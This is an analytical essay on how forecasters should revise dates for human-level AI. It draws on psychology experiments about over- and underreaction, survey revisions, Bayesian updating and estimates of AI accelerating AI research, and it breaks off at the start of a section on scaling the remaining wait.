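Since 2022, forecasts of what AI will be able to do on a computer have mostly been too low. Forecasters may be reacting too little to new results, or they may have started too low and reacted to each result about right. To tell which, we would have to compare how far a forecast moved with how far the evidence justified moving it. Nobody knows the justified amount for HLMI, but experimenters can set up problems where they can calculate it.

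### Experiments with a known right answer

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). A glowing reference from someone who barely knows the job applicant has high strength but low weight. They asked students to imagine a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, didn't tell them which side, and showed them the results of several series of spins. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Five heads and no tails give odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%, and so do 19 heads and 14 tails. The students were too confident after the five heads and far too unsure after the 33 spins.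 The proportion of heads affected their confidence nearly three times as much as the number of spins did, though the two should have counted equally.

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu studied how people judge whether a situation has changed. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls. They knew that the source of the balls started out mostly red and could switch once, at any point, to mostly blue. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch before each ball, from 2% to 20%, and how different the two sources were.

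Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 2% and the sources are 60% and 40% red, the probability that the source has switched is 3%. If the chance is 20% and the sources are 90% and 10% red, it is 69%. Participants' answers differed much less. They overreacted when switches were rare and a single ball was weak evidence, and they underreacted when switches were common and a single ball was strong evidence. Massey and Wu called this system neglect, because people focused on the ball and neglected the process that produced it.

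In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), the economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler varied only how informative a signal was. Participants started from even odds and saw a signal that was right a known share of the time, so the correct new probability was simply that share. People moved too far when the signal was weak and not far enough when it was strong, and the changeover came for signals that were right somewhere between 60% and 70% of the time. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and financial markets, where people have money at stake. (A strong signal here means an informative one. For Griffin and Tversky it would need both strength and weight.)

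Forecasters outside the laboratory can't calculate the right answer, but researchers can check which habits go with accuracy. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts, while the less skilled either resubmitted their first forecast or made a few large changes. However, the people who made small changes owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, so someone who starts with a poor forecast won't get the same benefit by copying them.

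Recency bias means giving the latest events more weight than they deserve as evidence. It differs from overreaction, which means changing a forecast too much, whatever the date of the evidence. In Griffin and Tversky's coin problem, the order of the spins is irrelevant, so giving the last few extra weight is a mistake. The last few draws do deserve extra weight in Massey and Wu's experiment, because the source of the balls may have switched. A reader of AI news can check for recency bias by imagining the same year's events in reverse order. If a robot's failure in March and a mathematical proof in September lead to an earlier forecast date than the reverse order would, the reader needs a reason, such as evidence that the pace of progress has changed.

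These results suggest that people will overreact to a single impressive demonstration, which is vivid but weak evidence about when machines will do every job, and underreact to a long run of steady gains on many tests, which is duller but more informative.

### Forecasts before and after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, in the middle of AI Digest's survey, which created something close to a field experiment. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) compared answers from before the announcement with answers from after it.

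The best score on FrontierMath was 2% before OpenAI reported a much higher score for o3, which the organizers put at 24% after allowing for its high running cost. That was more than the median early respondent had expected for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues show the two groups' medians only in charts, but the median of all respondents was 40%. This must lie between the two groups' medians, and the early median was below 24%, so the later one must have been at least 40%.

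The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The early respondents therefore missed by at least 17 points, and the later ones came closer unless their median was above 57%. The reaction to one announcement raised the forecast by 16 points or more within weeks, and very probably made it more accurate.

It did so even though the evidence was weaker than the headline suggested. The 24% was the organizers' own estimate, which they marked as unconfirmed. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all the problems and solutions except a set of 50. Four months later, the best score in the record used for the trend calculation above was still only 19%. A careful reader would have discounted the announcement and would probably have made a worse forecast for the end of 2025 as a result.

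On RE-Bench, people also generally forecast higher scores after the announcement. The organizers' list of the best RE-Bench results had no o3 score, so the later respondents were applying news about other tests to this one. The median forecast across all respondents was 1.1 and the actual result was 1.13, so the early group was a little too low and the later group was either closer or too high.

Part of o3's publicity was misleading. OpenAI reported 71.7% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but this was the best of five attempts at each problem, and the survey counted only single attempts. The best single-attempt score rose from 55% to 62% in December. The respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven points too high, the only clear overshoot among the five benchmarks. The 71.7% figure may have contributed, but the organizers do not give the medians before and after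 the announcement for this benchmark.

Forecasts for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, by contrast, turned out 20 points too low. The organizers had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. Some apparent underreaction is therefore due to forecasters not knowing about the latest results.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that different people answered before and after the announcement. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. If people with more bullish views answered later, the announcement had a smaller effect than the gap suggests. The questions also concerned benchmarks only a year ahead, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether people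 were right to move their HLMI dates after o3.

### A test that works before the outcome

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of forecasts that works even before anyone knows the outcome. A forecast that uses all the available information can change only because of new information. Since nobody can predict new information, nobody should be able to predict the next revision. For example, a person who says 50% today but expects to say 60% next year should say 60% now.

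Let Fₜ be the probability, stated at time t, that HLMI will arrive by some fixed year. The revision is rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁. If the forecast is efficient, the expected value of the next revision is always zero:

E(rₜ₊₁ | everything known at t) = 0

For example, the 2023 survey's curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the 50% falls to about 44%, as calculated earlier. If HLMI arrives by then, the 50% rises to 100%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 44.4% + 0.1 × 100%, or 50%, so the expected change is zero even though the forecast is certain to change.

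The test is whether, across many revisions, each one is related to the one before. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecasters are underreacting, because they are responding to the news gradually. If upward revisions tend to precede downward ones, the forecasters are overreacting and then correcting themselves. Nordhaus found the first pattern in published economic forecasts, which changed too gradually.

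The rule that consistent forecasts shouldn't drift predictably holds for probabilities and averages but not for medians. Suppose someone is 60% sure that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and 40% sure that it will arrive in 2060, and will learn next year which is right. Their median today is 2035. Next year it will either stay there or move to 2060, so on average it will move ten years later, even though their beliefs are consistent. A predictable drift in a survey's median date is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistent beliefs than a predictable drift in its probability for a fixed year.

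A group's average forecast can also move too little even when its individual members overreact. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer studied professional forecasters of the US economy in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). Individuals who raised their forecast tended to end up too high, a sign of overreaction. But the average forecast moved too little, because different forecasters noticed different news at different times. If AI surveys follow the same pattern, the published date may lag behind the evidence, and a reader who adjusts it using only their own judgment may still overshoot.

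### The 13-year jump in ESPAI

Across the three ESPAI waves with a published HLMI date, the median moved earlier twice, by one year and then by 13. This fits underreaction, but the first revision is tiny, and two are too few to show a pattern. In the same surveys, the date for the full automation of labor moved about 28 years later by 2022 and then 48 years earlier, to 2116. This reversal fits overreaction or noise, which is likely for dates a century away.

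The HLMI date from the December 2024 wave has not been published. If it is earlier than 2047, that would be a third move in the same direction.

Before interpreting the jump, we have to rule out more mundane explanations. Changed wording is the easiest to rule out because, as AI Impacts notes, the questions hardly changed. The respondents did change when the survey expanded from two venues to six, and hardly any design could guarantee that the new respondents thought like the old ones. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the organizers describing the two groups as "a similar participant pool".

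Suppose that authors from the original two venues made up half of the 2023 respondents, had not changed their minds since 2022, and gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2047. The other half, the newcomers, would have had to give it 60% for the combined figure to reach 50%. Researchers at neighboring conferences probably don't differ that much. The change in respondents may explain a few of the 13 years, but most of the shift was probably a real change of opinion.

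That opinion changed over 14 months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The researchers' dates for specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, which gives some reason to suspect that excitement played a part. IFLScience reports that the dates for language tasks moved a lot while those for driving a truck or running a marathon moved only slightly, and suggests that enthusiasm about chatbots may be the reason. Researchers who had reasoned task by task would have moved their HLMI dates less, because HLMI requires machines to drive trucks as well as handle language.

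Alternatively, the 2022 date was too late, and the chatbots made researchers notice. A respondent in 2016 or 2022 who had never seen one system handle many unrelated tasks could reasonably have thought that each task would need its own breakthrough. That was much harder to believe after GPT-4, and dropping the assumption would bring the HLMI date closer without changing the dates for tasks already expected soon. Nothing since 2023 suggests that researchers as a group had become too excited about AI's ability to do computer-based tasks. Even in December 2024, their date for a Millennium Prize solution was decades too late. For HLMI itself, we can't yet tell from the evidence whether researchers made a late correction or overcorrected.

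### The same people nine months apart

LEAP avoids the problem of changing respondents. In its first wave, in summer 2025, and its eighth, in spring 2026, panelists estimated how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The writer Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

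According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

New respondents and new wording cannot explain these increases, though people who stay in a panel for nine months may differ from those who leave. The changes are small compared with the disagreement among panelists. Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Since people moved in both directions after nine months of the same news, much of the movement must come from people rethinking their views on their own or answering a vague question differently on a different day.

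The average increase is consistent with Nordhaus's test, because everyone saw the same events, and if those events were surprising, everyone's forecasts should move the same way. The panel's forecasts would fail the test if they rose repeatedly, because the next rise would then be predictable. LEAP had asked this question only twice by spring 2026, so there is only one revision to examine.

The superforecasters may have underreacted. They started 0.36 below the experts and ended 0.17 below, so about half of the gap closed in nine months. Superforecasters were also less accurate than experts on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, and Todd found that superforecasters underestimated the progress of the past 18 months more than any other group except the public. Someone who knew this record in 2025 could have guessed that the superforecasters would move toward the experts, and could have adjusted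 the superforecasters' forecast in that direction in advance.

The comparison also shows why surveys that draw new people each time are hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. With that much disagreement, a different set of respondents can change the result even if nobody has learned anything.

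### A group that revises every few months

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members have since revised their forecasts often and in public, so their revisions are a useful case for deciding how quickly to react to news.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025. His median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when their AI 2027 scenario came out and around 2030 by that autumn. The group's new model, built in December 2025, gave later dates partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

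The dates moved earlier again in 2026. The table shows the forecasts of when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do; impressive new models |
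| August 16 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and company revenue |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to new measurements from METR. They had estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing the new data, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length needed for full coding automation from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

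The August change was smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of forecasting the same event, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and one that uses AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from the original method, which made the group somewhat more confident.

On November 10, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027 for AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The group calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the chance of so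 large a factor by November was under 4%.

In some ways, this is how good forecasters behave. The group revises often, gives its reasons and publishes dated curves that others can check later. It moved its forecasts later when progress disappointed and earlier when progress sped up. A change of direction is not by itself a sign of error, since the next revision to an efficient forecast is as likely to reverse the last one as to continue it. The August changes were also modest relative to the group's stated uncertainty. Lifland's median moved by about half a year, while his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

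The group also has some protection against recency bias because it plans to revise its forecasts every quarter, whether or not anything striking has happened. If someone revises only after striking results, they never move the date later in quiet months, so their forecast drifts earlier over time even if each revision is reasonable.

But there are also signs that forecasters overreact to news. By April, Kokotajlo had cut the expected wait for coding automation by more than a third in three months, whereas Atanasov and colleagues found that the best forecasters make small changes. Several of the reasons for the cut also came from the same few models. Opus 4.6 supplied data for the trend, helped make the trend look faster and led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement. Each of these changes may be justified, but a forecaster can easily count one good model three times this way. A strong impression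 of a model is also the kind of evidence that the students in Griffin and Tversky's study overrated.

All three changes in 2026 went in the same direction. This would happen a quarter of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way, so it is weak evidence that the group underreacted at each step. Estimates of progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario also rose, which similarly hints at underreaction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February and raised this to 75% in July. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. But part of that rise could already have been seen in February. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction would have given 75% then, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this the worse measure.

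The November revision is the hardest to judge because it rests on a striking estimate that may be imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as the group assumed, AI's contribution could range from about 1.2 times, which would have been unremarkable, to 2.4 times.

A calculation in the spirit of Griffin and Tversky shows how much this matters. Suppose the model's median for the factor was 1.3, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and suppose the range of 1.2 to 2.4 covers the truth 80% of the time. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate after seeing METR's figure of 1.7 is about 1.4. The measurement gets only a quarter of the weight because it is less precise than the model. Doubling the model's uncertainty, to reflect how far its median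 was from METR's figure, raises the estimate to about 1.5. Both estimates would still be a reason to expect faster progress than in August, but a weaker one than 1.7.

The group was aware of the risk and wrote that its model might contain errors and that it had reached no firm conclusion about why the earlier forecast was wrong. It also tried several simpler extrapolations that do not start from the 1.7, and most of these pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These are less independent than they look, because several use Anthropic's own figures on how much AI speeds up its staff or how much of their work it does, and METR's estimate is also about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that employees who are enthusiastic about their company's product may overstate how much it helps them.

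## What a surprising result implies about the date of human-level AI

An AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years earlier than AI researchers had forecast. Someone who therefore moves the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier is assuming that the proof is a sign that AI is progressing faster than the researchers expected, and that faster progress of that kind brings HLMI closer. Either assumption can be true when the other is false.

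### From a result to a date

Bayes' rule shows how strongly the proof supports the idea of faster progress. Suppose a reader starts out 25% sure that AI is progressing fast, meaning faster than the survey's respondents assumed, and 75% sure that it is progressing slowly, at the pace they assumed. Suppose also that a proof this early had a 50% chance of happening under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress. Then:

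P(fast | proof) = (0.25 × 0.50) / (0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.125 / 0.200 = 62.5%

The calculation is easier in odds. The reader starts at odds of 1 to 3 in favor of fast progress, and the proof was five times as likely under fast progress as under slow, so the new odds are 5 to 3. Only the ratio of these two likelihoods affects the update. A proof with a 5% chance under fast progress and a 1% chance under slow would have been far more surprising but would have moved the reader by the same amount.

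To get from the calculation above to a forecast of HLMI, the reader also needs the chance of HLMI in each case. The table shows two readers who both accept that calculation and start from the survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

| Reader's view | HLMI by 2047 if progress is fast | HLMI by 2047 if progress is slow | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace matters a lot for HLMI | 80% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
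| Pace matters little for HLMI | 57.5% | 47.5% | 50% | 54% |

Both readers have become 37.5 points more confident that progress is fast. The change in each reader's HLMI forecast is that rise multiplied by the gap between the fast and slow columns. The gap is 40 points for one reader and 10 for the other. Two people can therefore agree about what a result shows and still disagree about whether it should change the HLMI date.

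The 10% is easy to get wrong. It is the chance that this particular milestone would come very early under slow progress, which is the right number for someone who picked the milestone in advance. But the 2023 survey listed 39 tasks, and most readers hear about whichever one AI achieves most surprisingly. If each task had an independent 10% chance of coming that early under slow progress, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9³⁹, or 98%. Seeing one early milestone somewhere on the list would then raise the reader's estimate only from 25% to just over 25%. Counting the early and late milestones across the whole list avoids this problem.

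### Several results from one cause

Applying the same calculation to the hundreds of other open problems that AI has since solved would assume that those results have nothing in common with the proof, or with each other, except the pace of AI. If a second result met that condition and had the same 50% and 10% chances, the odds would rise from 5:3 to 25:3, a probability of 89%. A third such result would raise the probability to 98%.

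Results in the same field are rarely independent evidence about the pace of AI. A system that can solve a Millennium problem can probably solve many easier ones, whether AI progress in general is fast or slow. Suppose that, once the proof had arrived, the second result had a 90% chance under fast progress and a 75% chance under slow progress. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2 instead of 5, so the odds of fast progress rise only to 2 to 1, and the reader's probability of fast progress goes from 62.5% to 67%. If the same breakthrough was certain to produce both results, the second adds no evidence about the pace of progress.

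Measurements can share a cause, just as headlines can. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady-growth and accelerating curves to the history of four measures of AI ability, and tested which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agreement among three measures makes a quirk of any single one an unlikely explanation, but they are mostly one piece of evidence about the pace of AI because they share a cause.

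### A jump or a faster pace

An early result can also mean that AI made a one-time jump and then progressed at its previous rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers several explanations for an unusually large gain by Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The single data point may be misleading, or Anthropic, which had been lagging on the index, may have caught up. The company may also have increased its training compute unusually fast, which would bring future gains forward without speeding up later ones. Or AI may have started to learn general skills that compound, or to make Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

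A milestone that came early may look the same whether the cause was a one-time gain or a lasting increase in the pace of progress, but the two have very different consequences for a distant date. If we crudely treat the 2047 median as 20 years of progress still to go from the start of 2027, a one-time gain worth two years moves it to 2045, while a lasting doubling of the pace moves it to 2037.

Later data can help distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. He argues that this interpretation doesn't hold once Anthropic's internal models are included. Public releases alone may therefore leave out the most important evidence on this question.

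### Why a surprise may carry over

The most general argument for moving the HLMI date is that progress in different fields has common causes. Todd lists four, none of them specific to mathematics: training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. Epoch AI found that scores on mathematics and computer-use benchmarks rise with scores on programming benchmarks, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If so, a surprising result in mathematics is also some evidence about how well models can do everything else they do on a computer.

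Paid work is closer to HLMI than exam questions are. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The index tests whole projects that customers paid for, so the gain is harder to dismiss as skill at taking tests. However, it covers only work that freelancers can deliver remotely, and the best model still falls short on most of the projects.

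The strongest argument is that if AI speeds up AI research, progress on today's tasks shortens the wait for all the others, including those that current models are bad at.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The main evidence is METR's estimate, reported by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR's researchers studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff, and they found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

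Outsiders have only a limited ability to check the estimated doubling in pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The doubling is therefore an uncertain estimate from the middle of a wide range.

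Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her argument goes in steps:

- AI ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra speed. Had they supplied between half and two-thirds of progress before, they would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
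- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on trend, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor still. Her rough figure for today is 10 times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff similarly put the speedup from the latest model at up to 12 times by October 2026. Cotra points out that if the speedup grows as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

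Tadepalli (2026) had used the staff polls in an earlier article that largely agreed with METR, but he changed his mind in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He shows that if labor sped up even sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, and he doubts its researchers would accept that. OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trades, and by Tadepalli's account the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a labor speedup of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

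That figure probably understates the total effect. The question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, from late 2025, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. OpenAI may also differ from Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, experiment compute at twice its trend level would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Combining this with OpenAI's figure gives a speedup of roughly 1.4 times, the same as the estimate that includes other companies' models. By the crude arithmetic above, a lasting speedup of 1.4 times would move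 the 2047 date to about 2041, and a lasting speedup of 2 times would move it to 2037. Extra compute also differs from a feedback loop because a company can't keep raising compute above trend forever.

OpenAI's measurements suggest a real but uneven effect. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has many possible bottlenecks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of those that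 involved writing code for running finished models.

How much this should change a reader's view depends on what the reader expected. Mowshowitz was hardly surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. For readers who had believed Anthropic's estimate, METR's report mostly confirmed what they already thought.

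### The parts of HLMI that computer work doesn't reach

HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so its date depends on the kind of task that takes longest to automate. The chance of HLMI by a given year is the chance that machines can do all computer-based work by then, multiplied by the chance that they can also do all physical work by then, given that they can do the computer-based work.

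Suppose AI has an 83% chance of being able to do all computer-based work by 2047 and, if it can, a 60% chance of also being able to do all other work by then. Multiplying the two gives about 50%, the survey's chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Good news about computer-based work might raise the 83% to 95%, which would raise the chance of HLMI to 57%. Even if AI could do all computer-based work today, the chance of HLMI by 2047 would be no higher than 60% unless the news also changed the 60%.

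Faster AI research might lead to AI that can do physical work, since AI could design better robots or better ways of training them. Tadepalli doubts that this would follow automatically. People with long timelines, he writes, usually argue that external constraints, such as the need to collect data in other fields, will slow AI once it has mastered AI research. METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Even someone who accepts that forecast needs a separate one for jobs like plumbing and surgery to estimate when HLMI will arrive.

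How much a result matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a nonprofit that gives career advice, criticizes the definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict in one way and too lenient in another. The definition includes robotic skills, which lag behind other AI skills, so AI might do remote jobs well before meeting it. But it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so AI might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. An AI proof of a Millennium Prize problem would be good evidence about scientific insight but almost no evidence about robotic skills.

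### Evidence that fits both long and short timelines

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the computer-based work that remains. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are clean and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. METR has the same concern about its own estimate. According to Chan and Huamani, the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

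Some people with long timelines had always expected benchmark scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. Lifland expects it much sooner, and a crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are. For Erdil, a high score was about as likely under long timelines as under short ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and his date should hardly move.

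In the AI Digest survey, participants with short timelines and those with long ones forecast benchmarks about equally well, so a year of benchmark results gave little reason to prefer either group's date. Revenue grew much faster than both groups expected, which is at least a hint that AI is becoming useful more quickly than the skeptics thought.

The other common reason for keeping a late date is that AI has had little effect on employment. But even Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had expected no large effects by now. Suppose the chance of seeing no large effects by late 2026 was 80% if progress is fast and 95% if it is slow. A reader who had reached 62.5% for fast progress would then drop only to 58%. Slow adoption is also weaker evidence about HLMI than slow progress would be, because HLMI is about feasibility.

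### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risks. The people who forecast the near term well therefore did not share a view of the long term that a reader could adopt.

This is only indirect evidence about dates, because the estimates concerned risks. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Two people can both estimate 1.8% while disagreeing about whether powerful AI is likely this century, if one puts these chances at 90% and 2% and the other at 30% and 6%. Many of the 38 questions also concerned climate technology or weapons, and skill at forecasting those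 may not carry over to AI.

A more direct test will come from an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, both groups' forecasts will have been far too low, though the experts' much less so.

### A test for news

What a piece of news implies about the HLMI date depends mostly on whether the people surveyed would have answered differently had they known it, and whether it is relevant to the part of the HLMI definition that will take longest to meet. The table applies these two questions to some examples.

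| News | Would it have changed the respondents' answers? | Does it bear on the slowest part? |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds a payment processing site from scratch in 2027 | No, they already thought this likely by 2028 | No |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | Yes, they expected it around 2050 | Only if research-level reasoning was going to come last |
| AI roughly doubles the pace of one company's AI research | Yes | Only if faster AI research also brings better robots sooner |
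| A robot wires a new home as well as an electrician in 2028 | Yes, they expected it around 2040 | Yes |

The third row gets a "yes" because the researchers thought automated AI research was far off. 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

The task that now looks likely to take AI longest may not be the one survey respondents expected. In 2023 they expected AI to wire a house about ten years before it solved a Millennium problem, so their dates implied that mathematics was the greater obstacle. A surprising result in mathematics removes the reason for a late HLMI date from respondents who chose one because of mathematics. It gives much less reason to revise a date that was late because of wiring, surgery and plumbing. The published median combines both groups without showing how many respondents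 were in each.

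## Deciding how far to shift, and checking whether shifts help

Suppose a reader in December 2026 needs a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and thinks the survey's date is too late. AI Impacts gives no HLMI date in its overview of the December 2024 wave, so the baseline has to be the 2023 survey's forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The calculations also need several inputs that no survey supplies. The table marks these as assumed, and readers can substitute their own values.

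| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2027 and by 2047 | 10% and 50% | 2023 survey |
| Shape of the rest of the curve | Lognormal | Assumed, but close to the published figures |
| Actual wait for milestones as a share of the forecast wait | 0.6 | Assumed |
| Share of that correction to apply | 50% | Assumed |
| Date when AI can replace a company's programmers | May 2028 | Simple extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues |
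| Time from then until HLMI | 6 years | Assumed |
| Weight on the trend-based forecast | 25% or 50% | Assumed |
| The reader's own median | 2035 | Assumed |

### Removing the years that have passed

The calculations need a whole curve, and the two survey points don't determine one. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits well:

F(t) = Φ( ln((t − 2023) / 24) / 1.4 )

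F(t) is the chance of HLMI by the end of year t, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula gives 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. It also gives 22% by 2031 and 82% by 2110, while Adamczewski calculated 20% and 80% for those years from the survey answers.

The same formula puts a 7% chance on HLMI by the end of 2026. Machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the reader has to remove that 7% and spread the remaining 93% over the years ahead:

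F₂₆(t) = (F(t) − 0.07) / 0.93

The chance of HLMI by 2030 falls from 19% to 13%, and the median moves from 2047 to 2050. The 7% is enough to move the median three years because the curve rises by only about 1.2 points a year around 2047.

### Scaling the remaining wait

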